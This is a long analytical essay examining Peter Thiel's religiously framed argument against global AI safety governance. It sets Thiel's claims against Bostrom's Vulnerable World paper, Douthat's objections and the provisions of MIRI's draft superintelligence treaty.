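# Peter Thiel's Antichrist argument against global AI safety governance

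## Bostrom's vulnerable world paper and Thiel's first attacks on it, 2019 to 2024

Peter Thiel is an American investor and an influential intellectual on the American right. He co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. His best-known idea is the stagnation thesis, which holds that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. According to The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, he first argued it in public in 2011. Since 2022 he has added a political warning in religious language. He argues that people who fear that technology will end civilisation will accept a world government strong enough to prevent that, and that such a government would be an inescapable tyranny. He identifies that tyranny with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. By 2025 he was counting the philosopher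 Nick Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg among "the legionnaires of the Antichrist", as Reason (2025) reported.

### Antichrist, Armageddon and katechon

The Antichrist is a final deceiver who takes Christ's place. In the Bible, the word occurs only in the letters of John, but later readers linked it to the "man of lawlessness" in 2 Thessalonians and to the beast in Revelation that rules every nation. Thiel uses it for a person or system that rules the world by promising "peace and safety". He takes that slogan from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where destruction overtakes people just as they are saying it. The verse does not mention an Antichrist. The blogger agoat4zazzie observes in *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, a mocking but attentive review, that the speakers in the verse are unbelievers whom God takes by surprise. Thiel uses "Armageddon",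 the last battle in Revelation, to mean any technological catastrophe that ends civilisation.

Katechon is Greek for "restrainer". Paul tells the Thessalonians that something he never names is holding back the lawless man for now. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, turned this into a political idea, arguing that different powers had been the restrainer at different times. Thiel follows Schmitt warily, though theologians have since objected even to this cautious use. On Thiel's account, whatever restrains the Antichrist may also become the Antichrist. In February 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the *Political Theology* episode of Conversations with Tyler, that anti-communism had been the katechon from 1949 to 1989 and that after its victory it turned into a project for governing the world.

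His reason for thinking so comes from René Girard, the French literary critic and anthropologist who taught at Stanford when Thiel studied there. Girard held that people learn what to want by imitating one another, that rivals grow more alike the harder they fight, and that communities restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. He also thought that the atomic bomb had changed the meaning of apocalypse, since humans could now bring it about without God. Thiel likes to retell Girard's story that after 1945 Catholic priests stopped giving their Advent sermons on the end of the world, because congregations needed reassurance that nuclear weapons had nothing to do with Armageddon.

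### What Bostrom wrote

Thiel attacks Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Global Policy*. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

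Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history called "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the method themselves, and a ban on glass would fail because shards of it are everywhere. Out of millions of people, a few hundred would each destroy a city from hatred, greed or curiosity. In Bostrom's "optimistic" continuation, governments execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, civil wars continue until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

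The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one such ball. This means that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to commit acts that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that some, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

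Some black balls would work differently from easy nukes. A weapon that rewarded whoever struck first would endanger the world by giving a few governments an incentive to use it, while a much more severe form of global warming would endanger it through the small selfish acts of billions of people. Bostrom discusses AI only briefly. He lists it among the technologies that might one day tempt states into destructive use, and in a footnote he describes a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or fall behind someone more reckless.

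He then lists four theoretical ways to stabilise a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that a large population with the ordinary human range of them no longer exists.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing, the capacity to stop nearly any individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act.
4. Establish effective global governance.

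Bostrom says the first two hold "only limited promise". He calls a general halt to invention unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow particularly dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help little where a single willing person is enough to cause the disaster. He guesses that removing half of the willing people would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. That leaves policing and governance, and a general ability to stabilise the world would need both.

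To show how far policing might go, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a continuous feed to AI systems. When the software flags something suspicious, an officer in a "patriot monitoring station" checks the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation or dispatch a drone. Bostrom says in a footnote that the Orwellian names are deliberate. He reckons that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not estimate what the system would cost today.

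Bostrom's outright recommendations are much more modest. He advises scientists to stay away from bioweapons and from cheaper ways of enriching uranium. He suggests tracking materials in biology laboratories better, checking the backgrounds of staff, and having a few closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service. He writes that someone who wanted to protect civilisation might prudently start with such partial fixes.

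In the paper, the hypothesis gives a reason to favour worldwide surveillance and strong global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment" on whether the reasons for these powers outweigh the reasons against them. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the paper, also notes in his *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom never claims our world is in fact vulnerable.

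Still, one can make the paper sound milder than it is. Bostrom doubts that the world could safely wait for a black ball to appear before acting, since there might be only days or hours of warning. Governments might therefore have to build the surveillance system in advance and hold it in reserve. He concedes that this means "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of tyranny ready to be switched on, but replies that the risk might be worth accepting. He adds that if one malicious release of a virus could kill billions, a state that declined to watch its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

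Bostrom also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He recognizes that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good, because the regime need never permit an experiment that showed a better way. This is very nearly Thiel's own fear, though Thiel treats the paper as a manifesto for the side he opposes. Bostrom does not weigh this danger against the disasters that world government is meant to prevent, which is a serious omission. By his definition, a disaster from which humanity recovers can count as devastation, whereas a world tyranny that never ended would ruin the future permanently, so on his own scale world government could turn out worse than the devastation it was meant to prevent.

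### From patron to critic

Thiel was an early funder of the work he now attacks. *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) notes his early support for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post includes a transcript in which Thiel recalls that people around 2003 were still hopeful about AI. They thought a machine cleverer than any human would be dangerous and that making it friendly would take hard work, but that it should certainly be built. By 2015 the same people no longer seemed to Thiel to be pushing to build it. In his view, the institute had sunk into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp", and its outlook had gone from transhumanist to Luddite.

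Thiel found his confirmation in a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, in which MIRI "announces" a strategy of "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (making an AI's goals agree with human ones) and should try to die with slightly more dignity. The pessimism was real, despite the date and the gallows humour. Yudkowsky was urging his readers to keep working to improve the odds of survival, however poor, but Thiel read the post as surrender and compared it to handing out poison at Jonestown.

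Thiel read from the post in "The End of the Future", a talk he gave on 4 November 2022 at Stanford's Academic Freedom Conference. Much of the talk was about stagnation, which he now attributed partly to scientists' and the public's growing fear of where technology led, a fear he considered partly justified. Cowen, who spoke at the same conference, described the talk in *Videos from the Stanford academic freedom conference* (2022) as Thiel's "concessions to Greta". Thiel also conceded a point to Yudkowsky. If every agent is self-interested, he said, nobody could ever know that a superhuman AI was on humanity's side, and this was a deep problem that the field had avoided for 20 years.

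Thiel then compared Bostrom to the Mouth of Sauron, the dark lord's herald in Tolkien, describing him as a man who had nothing to say himself but was a useful guide to the spirit of the age. Thiel told the audience that Bostrom had a four-part programme, and read out the four options as things "you need to do" to stabilise the world. He joked that the second conflicted with university diversity policies, and said that the fourth had to apply everywhere, down to the last little island.

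Thiel's account of the paper is half wrong. Bostrom lists possibilities to examine, and he largely sets aside the two that make him sound most hostile to science and free thought. He rejects a general halt to research because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, a reason Thiel should like. He argues that people could safely go on inventing with policing and governance in place. The second option concerns motives, above all the wish to kill on a vast scale, and has no bearing on diversity of opinion. Thiel is more accurate about the other two options, policing and governance. Bostrom does say that a general solution needs both, and Thiel's remark about the little island fairly paraphrases the comparison with a failed state. Thiel's main mistake there is to present as a plan what Bostrom says would be needed if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true. For a reader who thinks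 the hypothesis is probably true, that difference is not very great.

### Oxford and the first replies

In January 2023 Thiel gave much the same speech at the Oxford Union, the student debating society, to open its 200th year. Both versions already referred to the Antichrist. According to agoat4zazzie, who compared them, Thiel quoted the verse from Thessalonians at Stanford but only the slogan at Oxford, and suggested in both speeches that a totalitarian world government might be worse than Armageddon. *A remarkable word of warning*, a column in the Christian magazine WORLD, described the Oxford speech as a defence of classical liberalism in an apocalyptic setting.

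The people Thiel had mocked first answered him on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. After the Stanford talk, one commenter objected that Thiel had fully accepted Bostrom's dilemma, in which either technology kills us or we become totalitarian, as a patient may die of cancer or of chemotherapy. Thiel thought the treatment was worse but proposed no third option. He also had not argued that science is less dangerous than Bostrom supposes. Hanson had at least tried to, writing that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. Another commenter could not tell whether Thiel believed in the danger from AI at all.

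Commenters on *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union* made similar points. One wrote that Thiel had "grossly misquoted" Bostrom's paper and had given no argument against AI risk on its merits. Thiel had complained that nobody offers fusion reactors as the answer to climate change, or better missile defence as the answer to nuclear weapons. Another commenter regretted that he hadn't given a technological answer to AI, saying Yudkowsky might have learned something from it.

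Some forum users defended Thiel. One suggested that he was attacking a culture that smothers progress instead of looking for a way through the dangers, and that such a culture could be unhealthy even if the technical worries behind it were sound. Another rejected Bostrom's hypothesis as unfalsifiable because it rests on inventions nobody has yet imagined. But the complaint about the missing third course was a fair criticism of both speeches. The closest thing to one in the exchange was Bostrom's list of partial fixes, which Thiel had left out.

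### The 2024 interviews

Thiel turned these remarks into something closer to an argument in a conversation with Cowen in Miami on 21 February 2024. Lists of existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. Thiel said they should also include a totalitarian world government, which he finds "at least as scary as the others". He did not dismiss the other fears, and said that fears about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

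Thiel also proposed a way for the Antichrist to take power. Two novels he admires, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, date from before the First World War and show an Antichrist taking over the world, but neither author explains how he does it beyond hypnotic speeches. Thiel finds this easy to explain after 1945, when the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Thiel's model is *One World or None*, a short 1946 film in which atomic scientists gave viewers the choice stated in its title.

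Cowen objected that the world looks more likely to break up than to unite. He could not imagine China taking over India, or any single power ruling the Middle East. Thiel replied that after 2001 people expected endless terrorism but got the Patriot Act and close monitoring of money instead. That is evidence that frightened governments watch their citizens more, but it does little to show that states merge. When Cowen asked which variables would show whether the West was muddling through, Thiel said the question was not "really empirical" but "somewhat analytic", which makes his forecast very hard to test.

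Thiel's summary of Bostrom's paper had meanwhile become even less accurate. He now described it as a short essay on how to stop all the AI risks by ridding the culture of heterodox ideas and setting up global policing and "compute governance", the control of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. The paper is neither short nor mainly about AI, and Bostrom does not propose compute governance in it.

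On 8 October 2024 Thiel spoke to Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He said that one can think of the Antichrist as a type, such as Nero or Napoleon; as a system, such as communism; or as the last dictator in person. He also gave a plainer case against a one-world state, which is that Californians can move to Texas when taxes rise, but subjects of a world state would have nowhere to go. He compared their position to living in an East Germany with no escape.

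Thiel added that to control AI, such a state would have to stop anyone from programming it, and so "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Bostrom does write that the authorities in his Panopticon could see whatever people type. But he designed the Panopticon for weapons that anybody can make at home. He puts the race to superintelligence in the other category, where the danger comes from a few states or powerful developers, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much there. Whether controlling AI requires the monitoring Thiel described therefore depends on how many people can build a dangerous system, a question Thiel did not take up.

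Thiel told Robinson that people should worry about both evils but "way more" about the Antichrist, because no one else does. Neglect is a reason to give a danger more attention, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. His better argument was that the world state might fail to prevent rogue AI, leaving humanity with tyranny and then rogue AI as well.

Thiel also told Robinson more about a third way. He had already said while taking questions at Oxford, in words that agoat4zazzie quotes, that he hoped for a future that led neither to Armageddon nor to "the totalitarian lockdown", and he had told Cowen that humanity must steer between the two dangers. He told Robinson that "one world or none" leaves a frightened listener only one option, while "Antichrist or Armageddon" offers two bad options and so makes people look for a third. He suggested that trade treaties be negotiated by people who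 do not believe in free trade, because they will hold out for good terms. He also said that not developing dangerous technologies would be more dangerous than developing them, because a society without growth turns into a nasty fight over a fixed pie and ends in autocracy. When Robinson asked what he was calling for, Thiel replied that the first step was "to think about these things really hard".

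## The argument in the 2025 interview and the San Francisco lectures

Thiel gave the most complete short version of his argument in an interview with Ross Douthat, a conservative Catholic columnist at The New York Times. The newspaper published the interview on 26 June 2025 as *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. That September, Thiel began four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The interview and lectures together provide enough detail to set out the argument in steps, though Thiel has not done so himself.

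### The interview

Douthat began with stagnation. Thiel said he still broadly held to his thesis. As an example, he said that ships, trains, cars and planes kept getting faster from about 1750 to 1970, ending with Concorde and the Apollo missions. He thought a stagnant society would eventually break down. He defined the middle class as the people who expect their children to do better than themselves, so the middle class disappears if people lose that expectation.

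When the interview turned to the Antichrist, Thiel again asked people to count a totalitarian world state among the existential risks. He called world government "the default political solution" to the other risks. He said that people want a United Nations "with real teeth" to control nuclear weapons, and global compute governance to control AI. He described the latter as a world government that controls all the computers and would "log every single keystroke" so that nobody could program a dangerous AI. He wondered whether this meant exchanging one danger for a worse one.

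Compute governance aims to control AI through hardware, not by monitoring keystrokes. Its proponents focus on chips and data centres because these are large, expensive and fairly easy to find. If inspectors can watch the data centres, they have much less need to watch what anyone types.

Thiel said that "One World or None", the atomic scientists' slogan of 1946, and "Antichrist or Armageddon" pose the same question, the first in atheist terms and the second in Christian terms. He repeated that the Antichrist would win power by constantly talking about Armageddon. He argued that in the 17th century, when science was young and confident, people could imagine an evil genius using a machine to seize the world. Now, he said, people are too frightened of science for that, and the politically powerful message is that science must stop. He said the modern Antichrist was "far more likely to be Greta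 Thunberg".

### How the lectures became public

According to the event listing, ACTS 17 Collective's *The Antichrist*, the lectures took place at the Commonwealth Club on four Mondays in 2025: 15, 22 and 29 September and 6 October. ACTS 17 Collective, the nonprofit that hosted them, takes its name from "Acknowledging Christ in Technology and Society". Each evening Thiel spoke for an hour, then took questions from Peter Robinson, who had interviewed him in 2024, and after that from the audience. The organisers sold tickets only for the whole series and declared it off the record. Smith (2025) reported in *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* that the series had sold out before it began.

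The contents of the lectures soon leaked. On 9 October Reuters published *Exclusive-Peter Thiel in talk on ‘Antichrist’ says he told Elon Musk* (Dastin, 2025), based on transcripts and audio. The Washington Post followed a day later with its own recordings. The Guardian and the libertarian magazine Reason also obtained material, as did a commentator hostile to Thiel, who checked transcripts against audio for *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* in The Nerd Reich. Thiel may not have minded. *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) quotes him telling one audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick". He later took the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville, where recordings leaked again, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

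### What Thiel told the audience

In the first lecture, Thiel described himself as a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal" whose only departure from liberal orthodoxy was his fear of the Antichrist. He then said, in the line most outlets quoted, that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". The AFP news report *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) also quotes his next sentence: "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer."

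Thiel ruled out Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who campaigns against AI regulation and so would be a very strange choice. The Guardian quotes Thiel as saying that it was "not Andreessen, by the way", because the Antichrist is popular, which was a joke at Andreessen's expense. The magazine Arc mistakenly lists Andreessen among the candidates Thiel named.

Thiel cited Matthew 24:6 to support his claim that the Antichrist will rise by talking about Armageddon. In that verse, Jesus tells the disciples that they will hear of wars and rumours of wars and should not be alarmed. It is a reasonable verse to cite against alarm, but it does not mention a ruler who exploits alarm.

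In the second lecture, Thiel grouped Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom, at least, had rejected a general halt to science in the paper Thiel dislikes. Thiel also brought in Leviathan, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's 1651 name for a sovereign strong enough to frighten people into peace. According to Reason, Thiel expects the Antichrist to use a new Leviathan to gain world power. On this account, the tyrant who ends up in charge of the strong state can be someone other than the people who asked for it, which makes the accusation against the "legionnaires" easier to understand.

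Thiel also thought the Antichrist would have to rise quickly, because one man has only one lifetime in which to rule the world. He expected a "youthful conqueror", since Christ and Alexander the Great both died at about 33. He thought money was now the fastest route to power, because Bill Gates was a billionaire at 31, though he did not think Gates was the Antichrist. Even without the numerology, which also includes the Buddha and Frodo Baggins, someone in such a hurry could hardly build a world state from nothing and would have to take over existing institutions.

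In the third lecture Thiel described such institutions. He said that over 25 quiet years governments had built "an incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture", and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". His examples included the Patriot Act, the erosion of Swiss banking secrecy, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit and SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. He also cited the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks in more than 100 countries report foreigners' accounts to the local tax office, which passes the details to the owner's home country. The United States does not take part in that scheme but taxes its own citizens wherever they live. Thiel connected all this with the passage in Revelation 13 where nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

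This is Thiel's best evidence. It shows that governments can build a nearly worldwide system of financial surveillance, piece by piece, without anyone voting for a world government. But they built it to catch tax evaders, terrorists and the targets of sanctions, and fear that civilisation would end played little part. The states involved also remained separate, and the most powerful of them declined to join one of the main schemes. The example therefore supports the view that global governance can grow quietly much more strongly than the view that it turns into a single state.

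Thiel also saw dangers beyond regulators and environmentalists. He called America "the natural candidate for Katechon" and for Antichrist, the centre of both the one-world state and the resistance to it. He saw another possible tyranny in "caesaropapist" rule, in which the same power rules church and state, so he worried that Vice President JD Vance, whose political career he had backed, was too close to the pope. His fondness for older forms of resistance is harder to reconcile with his classical liberalism. He praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s as a "rogue thing" outside the State Department, and looked back with some approval on an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff".

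Thiel said less about what should restrain the Antichrist now. He said large private fortunes might help, if taxes and sanctions did not take them first. Dastin reports that Thiel had urged Elon Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge, a promise by rich people to leave most of their wealth to charity. Using actuarial tables, Thiel calculated that the chance of Musk dying within a year meant an expected $1.4 billion going, in effect, to Gates. San Francisco was another possible restraint, although "godless" and "liberal", and Thiel and Robinson discussed whether Donald Trump might be one. But Thiel refused to give a "systematic formula". He asked his listeners to think for themselves, and told them in the last lecture that there "are choices we have to make".

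### The argument in five premises

The following version stays as close to Thiel's words as a continuous argument allows:

1. The dangers of technology, including AI, are real enough to be feared.
2. The usual remedy is global governance.
3. Governance strong enough to work becomes a lasting tyranny.
4. People who spread the fear help that tyranny to come, whatever they intend.
5. Stagnation is itself dangerous, and AI is the only large source of progress left.

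Therefore people should resist global AI safety governance.

Thiel stated the first premise outright when he told Douthat that AI obviously has its dangers. His lectures imply it too, since he complains there that the Antichrist would block inventions that might avert Armageddon, which makes sense only if Armageddon can happen. He does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is or explain how one would come about. The premise still matters because it separates him from people who think the danger is imaginary, who can oppose regulation as a waste without invoking the Antichrist.

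The second premise comes from his remark about the "default political solution". The remark fairly describes the atomic scientists of 1946. Applied to AI, it is a claim about current proposals and can be checked against them. Thiel moves within a few sentences from "one-world governance" to a one-world government, which is very different. States that sign a treaty and admit inspectors have a form of global governance, but they keep their own armies, courts and borders. This report uses the premise in the broad sense of governance, which makes it much easier to accept.

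That choice makes the argument depend heavily on the third premise, which needs the most reconstruction. Thiel plainly thinks a one-world state would be totalitarian, and the logged keystrokes suggest why. He had also told Robinson in 2024 that its subjects would have nowhere to go, which helps to explain why such a tyranny would last. But he does not explain why a treaty with a limited purpose must grow into such a state. His history of financial surveillance comes closest, since it shows powers spreading over 25 years with little public argument. A defender of Thiel could build on that by examining, for instance, whether the inspectors who enforce arms-control treaties have tended to acquire powers over other matters. Thiel did not discuss such cases.

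The fourth premise draws on Thiel's remarks about "legionnaires" and about a tyrant who talks constantly about Armageddon. The words "whatever they intend" are a charitable addition, and the argument depends only on the effects of what people say, not on their motives. But the premise adds nothing to the case against governance. If governance strong enough to work does become a lasting tyranny, people should refuse it whether or not Yudkowsky has frightened anyone. If it does not, frightening people into accepting it may benefit them.

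Thiel stated the fifth premise clearly to Douthat. He wanted more kinds of progress, such as travel to Mars and cures for dementia, and thought it unhealthy that so much depended on one technology. But he said of AI, "It's the only thing we have." He thought the alternative was total stagnation.

The conclusion is an inference from all this. Thiel is clearly hostile to AI regulation, but he did not tell Douthat that states should refuse every binding agreement on AI, and in San Francisco he declined to prescribe anything. The conclusion also does not follow from the five premises alone. If the dangers are real and governance would reduce them, refusing governance leaves them greater than they could be, and someone has to weigh that extra danger against the risk of tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 and raise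 the chance of permanent tyranny by 2 percentage points. A person who thought the two outcomes equally bad should sign it. Thiel would need to argue that the treaty would raise the risk of tyranny by more than it lowered the risk of catastrophe, or that tyranny is much worse. He has hinted at both arguments but has not offered figures for either.

### Douthat's two objections

Douthat doubted that the world could get from its present state to the tyranny Thiel describes. He argued that people would submit to a ruler who promised safety from AI only if they were convinced that AI was about to destroy them, which would first require a burst of alarming progress. He added that 20th-century dictators never knew enough about what was happening in their own countries, and that a global tyrant would need AI, or something as powerful, to solve that problem.

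Thiel answered that environmentalism was already very strong, and was the most powerful picture of the future in Europe, but he wasn't sure it was strong enough to create a world state. He then argued that the world had in a sense already submitted to 50 years of "peace and safetyism", a phrase he adapted from the disputed slogan in 1 Thessalonians. Other countries follow the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors. He said nobody could design a small reactor and simply build it in Argentina, because people would not trust the Argentine regulators.

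This account of stagnation does not answer Douthat's objection that the world was merely stagnant and was not living under the Antichrist. The regulators in Thiel's examples have influence abroad because other governments choose to follow them, and those governments can choose not to. China and Russia build reactors without American permission. Argentina began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014, under its own regulator, though a shortage of money later stalled the work. If excessive caution can spread by imitation, people who dislike it have reason to worry about regulators, but they need not expect a world state.

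Douthat's second, more personal objection was that Thiel might be hastening the thing he feared. Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, sells software that helps armies, police forces and intelligence agencies combine and search their data. Douthat suggested that an Antichrist who wanted to halt technology might make an exception for what Palantir had already built. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. Douthat said he didn't think so either, but still wanted to know how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel went back to the history of stagnation.

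He came closer to an answer in San Francisco. In the transcripts quoted by The Nerd Reich, he said that he had worked at PayPal on technology to evade the controls of the world's powers, that it had in some ways been "co-opted", and that people then needed new things such as Bitcoin. Companies like PayPal and Palantir might be "partially co-opted", he said, but would never be "simply in sync with DC". This candid reply concedes much of the point and amounts to a hope that the companies will keep some independence from the government that buys their products. A state also probably could not log every keystroke on earth without software that does what such products do now, on a larger scale.

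The two objections are stronger together than alone. Thiel presents technological progress and the world state as opposites, so that more of one means less of the other. If Douthat is right, the tyranny requires that progress, first to frighten people and then to watch them, so slowing AI might delay the Antichrist. Thiel could reply that AI will also help people resist, as he hoped PayPal and Bitcoin would, but then the outcome depends on who controls the systems, which faster progress does not determine.

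### How large AI is in the argument

Douthat also asked how big a thing AI was. Thiel called it "more than a nothing burger" but "less than the total transformation of our society". As a placeholder, he compared it to the internet of the late 1990s, which he estimated had added perhaps 1 per cent a year to economic growth for 10 or 15 years. Compounded, that would make the economy 10 to 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Thiel thought AI might create some great companies but was not sure it would end the stagnation. He also doubted that a superhuman intelligence would quickly solve everything else, because the world already had plenty of clever people and was stuck for other reasons.

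This modest estimate is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise. If AI is about as important as the early internet, slowing it for some years would be expensive but would hardly decide whether society holds together. AI would also not be an obvious cause of Armageddon, and the demand for a world government to contain it would probably never become very strong. If AI turns out to be far more powerful, Thiel's reason for wanting it and Yudkowsky's reason for fearing it both become stronger, and the estimate gives no reason to expect the benefits to grow while the dangers stay small.

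Thiel might say that AI matters because progress has stopped everywhere else, so even a moderate source of growth is too valuable to risk. This is consistent and seems to be what he meant by calling AI the only thing we have. But by his own account, regulators and a frightened public stopped progress on reactors and medicines. Someone who believed that would have the most to gain from removing the restraints on those fields, and an international agreement confined to advanced AI would not prevent that.

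## How AI safety and governance writers replied

Thiel has said that the Antichrist would probably pass for "a great humanitarian", a generous philanthropist and an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them work on AI safety. Some members responded by trying to state his argument fairly. In its religious form, the argument is roughly that the Antichrist will try to slow AI in the name of peace and safety, effective altruists want to slow AI in the name of safety, and so effective altruists are the Antichrist. This is a bad inference because different groups can have something in common, as police officers and bank robbers do when they carry guns.

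The secular version of Thiel's argument is better than the religious one. In this version, would-be tyrants often claim they need power to protect people from a great threat, and one can spot them because they demand large sacrifices to counter a threat that isn't very large. On this view, AI safety fits the pattern because AI will change less than people fear, while regulation would stifle the only large source of growth left, so people should accept more risk from new technology.

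This version requires the danger to be small, whereas the five premises drawn from Thiel's interviews and lectures assume it is real. If the danger is small, nobody needs to weigh tyranny against catastrophe. But the argument then depends on a forecast about AI, which Thiel has supported with little more than a comparison to the early internet. One effective altruist who follows his interviews closely complained that he attacks the movement's "vibe" and political leanings without addressing technical disagreements, but thought some of his broader criticisms had a point. Another objected that the movement had not ignored lasting totalitarianism, since it had long paid attention to China.

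Yudkowsky told The Washington Post, in a reply quoted by The Nerd Reich, that he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not think Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief. A sharper religious reply draws on the ESV Study Bible, which links the "peace and safety" verse to Jeremiah 6:14, about false prophets who assured people that all was well when invasion was coming. On that reading, the people who promise peace and safety are the ones who say there is nothing to fear from AI.

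### What the draft treaties would control

Yudkowsky gives his political answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares. It came out in September 2025, the month Thiel's San Francisco lectures began. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like present methods. They want a worldwide ban. They suggest more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring.

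The website for *If Anyone Builds It* has a full treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which doubles that figure. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it only as an illustration. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a closely related version at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thiel's second premise is that global governance is the usual remedy for technological danger, and these texts confirm it for Yudkowsky's side of the debate. Readers can also use them to check what such governance would involve.

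Both drafts limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban would immediately rule out runs as large as some already completed, since Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

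The drafts also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen of these chips at full capacity would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a large secret run on unregistered hardware would be very slow. In the declared facilities, inspectors might measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. Nobody would monitor what people type on their laptops, so Thiel's claim that compute governance means logging "every single keystroke" is wrong about these proposals, which are among the strictest on offer.

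However, the claim becomes more plausible over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to shrink to less than one chip within three years to give the same protection, and inspectors would soon have to check home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that trying to would be morally undesirable. To avoid this problem, they propose restricting research that reduces the computation needed for training.

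This moves the surveillance from computers to researchers. The restrictions cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. For prohibited work, they also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Under the website's draft, they would also monitor researchers' whereabouts, a word that Scher and colleagues leave out. According to a footnote in both texts, states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence.

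How many people this would affect depends on where the authorities draw the line. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, but that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The treaty would try to stop the main line of progress in one science. It would leave medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling unrestricted, so it would not "stop all science", as Thiel says the Antichrist would. A classical liberal still has good reason to dislike the means.

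### Who would enforce them

Under the website's draft, a new International Superintelligence Agency would carry out inspections. If its executive council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The agency would have no army. The council could respond to violations by calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions", which member states would carry out. These include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

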